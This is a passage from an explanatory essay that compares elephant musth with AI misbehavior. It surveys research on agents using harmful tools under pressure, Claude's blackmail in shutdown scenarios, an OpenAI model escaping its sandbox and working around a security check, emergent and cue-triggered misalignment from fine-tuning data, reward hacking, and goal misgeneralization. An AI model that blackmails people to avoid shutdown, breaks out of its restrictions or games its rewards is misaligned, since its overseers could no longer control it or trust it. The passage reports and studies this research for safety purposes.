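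Part of the rise may come from the length of the runs rather than the pressure. The baseline covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the full test has up to 13 rounds, and the safe tool keeps failing throughout. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of failing in each of 13 independent rounds, it would fail in 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 47%, of scenarios, close to the observed 46.1%. This calculation exaggerates the effect of repetition because the rounds aren't independent. A model that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse again. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, about half the observed rate, so repetition can't fully explain that model's rise.

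Some other evidence suggests that pressure was the cause. More than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful tool calls came immediately after a pressure message, and agents often cited the pressure to justify their actions. But a neutral reminder to finish the job might also have prompted some of those calls. Replacing the pressure messages with 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being reminded.

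All of this happened through the input. The messages stayed in the context for the rest of the run, so their effect could last longer than that of a single emotional sentence. The steering experiments with "desperate" and "calm" suggest that some of the effect in the blackmail test works through activations. Sehwag and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether activations played a similar role in their agents.

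### A task that safety training didn't cover

Failure rates in PropensityBench also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 65.5% of the biology scenarios and 90.5% of the self-proliferation scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained their models to refuse self-proliferation. They didn't test this, but two pieces of work at Anthropic support this explanation.

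In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training setup and had become misaligned in other ways too. The researchers gave these models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

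This resembles the rats that learned while hungry to stop pressing a lever, then pressed it again when full. The safety training taught the models restraint in one setting, and much of it didn't carry over to another. The models' weights had changed when they learned to cheat and again in safety training, but both changes came before the tests. Only the input differed between the chat test and the agentic test, and repeating the chat test, however often, wouldn't have revealed the problem.

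The evidence is less settled on how much bad behavior reward hacking leads to. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from recent evidence that reward hacking generalizes widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found that reward hacking on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. These results may not conflict, since the two companies used different models, training and tests.

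Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, an approach that had worked when people mostly used the models for chat. Kutasov and colleagues now think the main cause of the blackmail was that this training didn't extend to agentic situations, where the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction, about how an AI character behaves. They had also considered whether other parts of training accidentally rewarded blackmail.

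Their evidence for this is that misbehavior fell when they improved the safety data or the stories about AI in the model's training data, and kept falling during later reinforcement learning. If the later training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

They also changed the existing exercises slightly, keeping each user's harmful request but adding more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. Behavior on the agentic tests then improved noticeably faster during training, even though the model never had to act as an agent in these exercises. Perhaps the mere presence of tools in the context had been part of what made the blackmail scenario unfamiliar.

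### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on examples of a particular task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is the name for broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

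Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that insecure code isn't the only training data that can make a model broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math, and produce correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 unrelated questions. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and correct answers didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

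Training with rewards instead of examples also produced the effect. When o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, was rewarded for inaccurate answers, it became more misaligned as the training went on. Before this training, o3-mini often mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT, but some of the retrained versions described themselves as having a "bad boy persona" instead.

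#### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text, and it had 2.1 million features.

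The researchers ran the same test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest being one they called the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

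Of the AI changes in this section, this one comes closest to a rise in testosterone. The activity of a single internal feature went up, affected answers on many unrelated subjects, and stayed up from one conversation to the next. That activity is also evidence separate from the bad behavior, because it distinguished aligned from misaligned models and sometimes rose before the ordinary tests found any misalignment.

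But the feature stays active only because the weights changed, so this isn't a state-dependent breakdown. The model needs more training to recover, though surprisingly little. For a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment on Wang and colleagues' tests. This quick recovery suggests that the original good behavior survived the insecure-code training, much as an animal relearns an extinguished response faster than it first learned it.

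The fine-tuning data in these experiments were deliberately bad. With natural, human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So fine-tuning on ordinary material of mixed quality probably wouldn't produce results this dramatic.

#### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

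A model that seems to have recovered may still be misaligned in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned several models on mixtures of good and bad data, or on bad data followed by good. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with something in the prompt that resembled the bad data.

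In one experiment, the training data were recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. The trained model answered ordinary questions properly but sometimes gave malicious answers when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. In the experiments that combined insecure code with good chat, the cue was an instruction to format the answer to a non-programming question as Python code. In the last experiment in the table, users had asked for the insecure code for teaching, and the cue was a note that the question was for class materials and served a legitimate purpose.

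| Fine-tuning | Model | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good chat | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
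| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The fourth row is relevant to the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw after 200 examples. Even after training on 10,000 good examples, the model misbehaved about ten times as often with the cue as without it. But it misbehaved in only 0.41% of answers with the cue, so the later training had removed almost all of the problem. Mixing the good data with the bad from the start worked much less well, and developers may do this unknowingly if some bad examples slip into a large collection.

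Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior appropriate, for instance by saying that cheating on the tests is allowed. Training on the behavior should then not make the model worse in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method cut misalignment after reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

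In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, an instruction used in training became a cue for unwanted behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When they asked the model its name in the same format as those answers, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the new models claimed to be Hitler almost every time the prompt included that instruction, and hardly ever when it didn't. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the claim, although it means the opposite. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced far fewer triggers.

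Two features of Anthropic's training reduced the problem without removing it. Training on text that the model itself had written lowered GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Part of this second drop remained when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the answers from the same model, so the reasoning can't account for all of it.

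These are small fine-tuning experiments, not the large-scale reinforcement learning that companies use. The researchers knew which cue to try because they had made the data. A tester who hadn't seen the data would be unlikely to guess that the cue involved fish.

Of these cases, conditional misalignment would probably look most like musth to an outsider. The model behaves well, then misbehaves in many ways at once, then behaves well again, all without retraining. Fine-tuning made a lasting change in the weights, but the model's condition stayed the same between the good answers and the bad ones, and only the wording of the prompt changed.

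### Very long runs

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal over a long run. The LLaMA-2-70B model that lost its assigned character within eight rounds of conversation is a small example. Agents can now work on a single task for hours or days, so drift has much longer to develop.

The best recent evidence from actual use is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company let a limited number of its staff use the model under monitoring, saw bad behavior that its tests had missed, and paused access.

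In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which required entrants to post publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later record-setting entries.

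In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

In both cases the model kept its goal but ignored a limit on how to reach it, so neither is really goal drift. Persistence made this more likely, because a system that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something wrong. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. Even if nothing about the agent changes, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over 10 steps and about 63% over 1,000 steps.

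OpenAI also found something closer to drift. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from forgetting and how much from having more opportunities to misbehave. Comparing the rate of unwanted actions per step early and late in the same runs would help. If the rate stays constant, longer runs just contain more opportunities, but if it rises, something in the context is weakening the model's restraint.

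In either case, the weights stay the same throughout the run and only the context grows. Restarting the model with an empty context therefore returns it exactly to its starting state, whereas an animal that has worked too long stays tired even if its keeper takes it somewhere new.

After the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model, and added a monitor that watches the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. It then replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

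### Are the tests too artificial?

Many of these results come from situations researchers invented, so critics can reasonably doubt that they predict ordinary behavior. Few companies would leave evidence of an affair in the inbox of an AI system they were about to shut down. In PropensityBench, the safe tool never works, so an agent can finish its task only by doing harm. If a model recognizes such a setup as a test, its behavior may show little beyond how it responds to tests.

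Models that recognize a test could bias its results in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check. The 2026 international assessment found that some models can tell tests from real use and adjust their behavior accordingly, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models that can reason about how people evaluate them. A model might also behave worse if it takes the scenario for fiction and plays the part. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in a similar way, saying that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

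If the model was completing a story when it made the threat, that weakens the claim that it wanted to survive, but the behavior could still do harm. An agent with access to a real inbox would send a real threat in either case. The practical risk depends on how often the model would treat a real situation as the start of such a story, which a staged test can't measure.

The objection is weaker against PropensityBench. Tools fail in ordinary work, and the agents could always stop, as GPT-4o often did. Sehwag and colleagues also had 54 reviewers from 13 countries check the scenarios for realism, and removed those the reviewers found incoherent. Still, a typical working day doesn't include 12 increasingly desperate messages from ever more senior people, so the benchmark is better evidence that restraint can fail than of how often it does.

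The strongest evidence against this criticism comes from OpenAI's long-running model. The speedrun contest was an internal evaluation, but it tested research ability, and nobody had designed it to tempt the model into breaking a rule. The model's post was real, and strangers used it. OpenAI partly accepts the criticism, writing that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. But it found that when it improved a model on tests drawn from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use.

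A test can miss bad behavior even when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the usual questions because those questions didn't mention fish or Python. This explanation doesn't depend on the models distinguishing tests from real use, so removing every clue that a scenario was artificial would not have exposed the problem.

Replaying recorded work could answer some of these doubts. A developer could take a long real session, stop it just before a sensitive decision, and let several models continue it in a sealed copy of the environment. Each model would see the messy context of an actual job instead of a scenario written to tempt it. OpenAI ran similar replays but warns that the copies are imperfect and that a model won't always repeat the same action.

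### What later training has fixed

Anthropic has greatly reduced blackmail and related behavior by its models. Kutasov and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting temptation in new scenarios of the same kind, but the rate fell only to 15%.

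They then produced examples in which the AI system discussed its values and explained why the harmful option was wrong. They generated these answers with added instructions about openness and respect for rules, and deleted the instructions before training. These examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. Both sets of examples showed the same actions, so the reasons must have made the difference.

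In a third approach, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which the user faced an ethical problem and asked for advice. The model never had to act, and no one threatened it. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Before training, Claude reviewed each answer and rewrote it to fit its constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. Without this essential step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

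Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI characters, also helped. In one set of experiments, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail on the test. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The zero scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors are better evidence because those models had no such training.

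Later models' perfect scores on the blackmail scenario might partly reflect familiarity with a famous test. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so those models can't have read about it, but later ones may have. Familiarity wouldn't explain why the later models also did better on broader checks of their behavior.

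Anthropic says its checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it. They found that Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under other names, so it would be useful to test the newest models on unpublished dilemmas under a name other than Claude and see whether their scores stay at zero.

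## How does a hormone-driven breakdown differ from goal misgeneralization?

Anthropic blamed the blackmail on safety training that didn't extend from conversations to agentic work. Researchers had already produced a clearer example of this kind of failure in video games, called goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its trainers didn't intend. From the outside it can look like musth, because a capable and apparently well-trained animal or machine stops behaving as its trainers wanted. But musth is a change inside the bull, whereas in goal misgeneralization the surroundings change and the system keeps doing what it had already learned.

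### Failures of ability and failures of goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for an agent trained with a reward, R. It occurs if some aspect of the agent's surroundings changes and the agent then earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to be maximizing a different reward, R′. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioral objective.

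An agent can also do badly in new surroundings because it lacks the ability to cope with them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order changed each time, but in training an expert bot always visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot around the obstacles and kept losing points. It could see the lost points but kept following the bot. An agent moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's skill made its score worse.

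Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish the two failures. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing a goal with how probable it is if the agent is a "device", which follows a fixed rule about what to do when it faces a wall, an empty square and so on. They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The probability that the path came from a goal-pursuing agent was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong goal and about 0.07 for a path that showed a failure of ability. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so the test is more useful for clarifying the definition than for detecting the problem in practice.

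Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, to include systems that learn without rewards. They call a system capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behavior is consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent that goal internally or to want anything, and it doesn't require a mistake in the reward. Unlike a reward hacker, a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward that trained it.

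### What the CoinRun agent learned

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

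*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels, by running into it on the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

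The training reward couldn't have prevented this. Suppose q is the probability that an agent reaches the right-hand end of a level alive. Since the coin is always there in training, the average scores are:

average reward for "get the coin" = 10 × q

average reward for "go right" = 10 × q

Both goals also require the same moves in the same places. Training adjusts the weights based on the agent's moves and points, so it has no information that favors one goal over the other. A more accurate reward wouldn't have helped, because the reward was already correct on every level.

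Something other than the reward must therefore determine which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the unintended goal, or proxy, when it depends on simpler features or is achieved more often than the intended one. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, including those it didn't need.

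Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simple maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line. Many chose the green line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the particular mazes. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the agents had apparently learned to detect it mainly through one of the two. Detecting either color had worked equally well in training.

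#### Was the coin ever the goal?

The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses moves and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and that adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times, though it should have stopped there if it had learned to reach the wall. The critic had learned to treat the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part that chose moves had learned to move right.

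Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal features leave out the coin. They trained two helper programs to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. The program that saw the game's image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The program that saw only the agent's internal features called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead.

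*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) addresses the same question with a formal definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome only if it would change its behavior once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. The ordinary CoinRun agent wouldn't, so the paper concludes that "getting the coin was not intended". This holds even on the training levels, where the agent did get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does change its behavior, so it does intend to get them.

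### Training on levels that separate the two goals

The obvious remedy is to include some training levels in which going right and getting the coin are different. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though the direct penalty for going right is small in such a mixture. Armstrong's agent missed a randomly placed coin about 41% of the time, so in this mixture it would miss the coin in 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of all levels, on top of any it would have missed anyway. The right proportion depends on the game.

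It is harder when trainers don't know which wrong goal to guard against. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find the useful levels without naming the wrong goal in advance. They use regret, the difference between the best score anyone could get on a level and the score the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

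Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. The goal is to minimize the agent's regret on the worst mixture the adversary can choose.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the mazes, and the mouse has learned to go to that corner. Ignoring any cheese it finds by accident, its average score is 0.99, so it passes if training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. The adversary would instead choose only mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The mouse would score 0 there and a perfect mouse would score 1, so the mouse's regret would be 1, which is far too high to pass.

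Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing the ones with the lowest scores. Every mouse scores 0 in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary looking for low scores might choose it and teach the mouse nothing. An adversary looking for high regret would skip that maze, because no mouse could do better than 0 and so the regret is also 0.

Let α be the proportion of training levels where the goals call for different behavior, and ε the shortfall from the best possible result that training allows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. They also prove that any agent within ε of the best possible minimax regret is within ε of the best possible score on any later mixture of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The first result shows only that the failure is possible, because it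 doesn't account for which goal is easier for a network to learn.

The experiments used three maze games. With ordinary training, about 10% of the levels had to be separating levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer. The most flexible one did well with every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible score for each maze. In practice a trainer has to estimate that score. When the estimate was the highest score the agent had achieved, the same method did worse than ordinary training on a game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well on the separating levels by chance, so the estimate was too low and understated the agent's regret.

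The approach also assumes that trainers can create separating levels and score them correctly. This is easy in a maze but harder for an assistant that reads other people's email, because the trainers may disagree about what it should have done. Mahouts cannot create the equivalent training conditions, because they cannot induce musth on demand.

### Evidence from outside games

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization "currently weak", even though systems very often meet situations unlike their training. All her examples were demonstrations, sometimes with crude differences between training and test, and she found no real-world harm. The example she calls CoinRun is actually Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, but her criticism applies to both. She also noted that researchers could observe only what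 a system did, and that a wrong goal in real use would often look like a lack of ability. An image classifier that has learned to call any tumor photographed beside a ruler malignant is bad at diagnosis, so it would probably not stay in use for long.

Hadshar was cautious even though the six researchers she interviewed all worked on existential risk from AI. There was already some evidence from a language model, but the harm was trivial. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked the user for two unknown numbers and then did a sum. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

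Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, have since built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school math problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. The reward was correct every time, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, close to chance, compared with 82% after normal training.

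Some models still did the math but then chose the wrong answer. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, classified about 66% of Qwen2.5 3B's responses as containing reasoning that supported the right answer followed by a wrong choice. A stricter check that looked only for the right number gave about 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This is still a partial answer to Hadshar's objection about ability, because the model's written reasoning showed that it could still do the math. The habit of choosing A also spread beyond math in some models. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after normal training.

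The larger Qwen models mostly didn't rely on the shortcut, though size didn't reliably predict this across all the models. The test was about as crude as CoinRun, since any developer who looked at the data would notice that the answer was always A. The test extends goal misgeneralization to language models but doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

Anthropic's blackmail tests are closer to the evidence Hadshar found missing, because they involved commercial models and a less obvious gap in training. The models stayed competent and pursued something their developers didn't want. But it is hard to name the wrong goal they had learned, particularly if, as Anthropic now thinks, they were continuing a dramatic story. The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model happened in real use, but the model was pursuing its assigned task and ignoring a limit. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate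 Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists both emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization as forms of unintended generalization, though emergent misalignment involves bad training data.

Evidence that models can learn a wrong goal from a correct reward has grown stronger since 2023, but evidence that this has caused harm in deployed systems has not.

### Three cases for a bull, a game agent and a language model

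We can tell goal misgeneralization from a state-dependent breakdown by changing the situation and the internal state one at a time. The language model in the table is one like Llama 3.1 8B after it was trained on questions whose right answer was always A.

| Case | Bull | CoinRun agent | Language model with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Outside musth, he obeys the mahouts he knows | The coin is at the far right, and the agent reaches it | The right answer is at A, and the model chooses A |
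| New situation, same state | Outside musth, he may refuse an unfamiliar handler | The coin is elsewhere, and the agent runs past it to the end | The right answer is at B, C or D, and the model usually still chooses A |
| Same situation, new state | In musth, he may refuse or attack a man he used to obey | This can't happen, because the agent has no state that could change | This can't happen in ordinary use, because the same context gives the same probabilities |

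The bull's characteristic failure is in the bottom row, while the two AI systems' failures are in the middle row. The CoinRun agent is an especially clear case because it has no memory. It chooses each move from the current picture alone, so the same picture always gives the same probabilities for its next move. An agent with memory could react differently to the same picture after different events. But its memory would depend on what it had seen, much as a language model's activations depend on its context, so a researcher could recreate the change by replaying the earlier pictures.

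A researcher can fill the bottom cell for a language model by steering its activations, but steering is an outside intervention. The evidence in the bull's cell is also somewhat confounded, because Babul's regular mahouts were away when he defied Bharat. In the best test, the same handler would give the same commands in the same place before and during musth.

A bull that refuses a stranger's commands outside musth may resemble the CoinRun agent without having learned a wrong goal. Many of the working elephants in Myanmar obeyed only their own mahouts, perhaps because nobody had taught them to obey anyone else or because they had correctly learned whom to obey.

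### Where the unwanted goal comes from

The bull had a drive to mate and fight before anyone trained him, and taming taught him behavior that normally keeps that drive in check. The CoinRun agent began with random weights and had no such drive to suppress. The same training that made it good at avoiding monsters also gave it the habit of running right.

One way to tell an inherited goal from a learned one is to ask what the system would have done without the training. Wild bull elephants that have never had a mahout also come into musth, so the bull's drive is inherited. Mishra and colleagues made the equivalent check with a question that offered a harmful option and an honest one. After biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. The untrained model, and a copy trained with the answers in random positions, almost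 never chose it in either position. The biased training had therefore created a preference for A rather than for harm. This was a single question, so the result can't be generalized to the model's values.

The two failures are most alike in leaving competence largely intact. A bull in musth is as strong as ever and can still carry out commands for some people, and the CoinRun agent still jumps over monsters. This makes both failures more dangerous than a loss of ability. A keeper, for example, would have much less to fear from a bull that musth made clumsy and confused.

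A hormone-driven breakdown and goal misgeneralization end differently. A musth passes by itself, even if nothing around the bull changes. The CoinRun agent's failure lasts as long as the coin is in the wrong place and stops when someone moves it back. Moving the coin back only hides the wrong goal, though, and the agent will run past the next misplaced coin. When the bull obeys again, his drive has actually weakened, even if it will strengthen later.

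This affects how much a return to good behavior should reassure anyone. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more steps of training with the right answers in random positions. Qwen2.5 3B almost completely stopped reasoning to the right answer and then choosing a wrong one. But in two of three runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. A tester who checked only the math could have mistaken this partial recovery for a complete one. A mahout who sees a bull working calmly after musth can also conclude too early that the bull has recovered, because the bull's testosterone may still be falling.

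The two failures need different remedies because they have different causes. Keepers can weaken a musth, keep rivals away, or stay away from the bull until it passes, all without teaching him anything. Getting the CoinRun agent to get the coin requires changing what it has learned, usually by training it on levels where the coin is not at the end.

Sometimes very little extra information is enough to correct a misgeneralized goal. An agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, and Armstrong and colleagues' method then produced two guesses about what it was supposed to do, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person chose between them by picking one of two pictures. After more training toward the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The result needs independent confirmation, because the team tested the method on one game and it belongs to Aligned AI, the company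 where Armstrong and one of his co-authors worked. Clarifying the goal would hardly help with a bull in musth, because he already knows what his mahout wants.

Another remedy is for the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask whenever it was unsure of its next move. This improved its performance, but it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. An agent can be confident and wrong because a situation that matters to its trainers may look ordinary in terms of what it has learned, as a coin in the middle of a level apparently did to the CoinRun agent.

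### Is musth a distribution shift inside the animal?

Musth could count as a distribution shift if we treat the bull's hormones as part of his circumstances. We can describe each moment by a pair (s, m), where s is the surroundings and m is the hormonal state. Taming covers many values of s but only low values of m, because it happens when the bull is a calf. His first musth takes him outside the range of his training, just as a misplaced coin takes the agent outside its own.

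This description is reasonable, and the finding that hunger can act as a context for rats, much as a room does, supports it. On this view, practicing commands during musth would serve the same purpose as the few misplaced coins in CoinRun training.

A shift can also begin without anyone altering the surroundings from outside. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields that protected it and destroyed monsters. The training games lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed every monster early on, and this agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Only the game board had changed, though an observer might think the agent's appetite for shields had grown. Longer training games fixed the problem. The monsters' absence was visible to the agent and to anyone watching, whereas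 musth changes the bull even when he stays in the same place with the same people.

But goal misgeneralization, in Langosco and colleagues' account, requires both a distribution shift and a proxy that went along with the intended goal during training. Going right was such a proxy for the CoinRun agent because it earned points. Challenging rivals isn't a proxy for obedience, because a young elephant's mahout never rewarded him for it.

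A defender of the comparison could reply that the bull learned the longer rule "obey outside musth, and challenge rivals in musth." This rule fits everything he did in training, because he had never been in musth. Shah and colleagues' definition concerns behavior, not where a goal came from, so the bull might qualify. I think the reply works if the aim is only to classify what the bull does. But taming didn't teach him the second half of the rule, which wild bulls also follow.

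The difference affects what more training can achieve. If the coin appears in enough different places during training, the CoinRun agent learns to pursue the coin itself, and no separate urge to go right needs to remain. Practice during musth might teach a bull to obey in that state, but it would not stop his hormones from amplifying the pull of a rival.

### Is pretraining a model's inheritance?

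The distinction between inherited and learned goals also seems less clear for a language model than for the CoinRun agent. Post-training starts from pretrained weights, and Anthropic traced both Claude's emotion patterns and much of its blackmail to pretraining. These tendencies exist before post-training begins, just as an elephant's tendency to go into musth exists before a mahout trains it.

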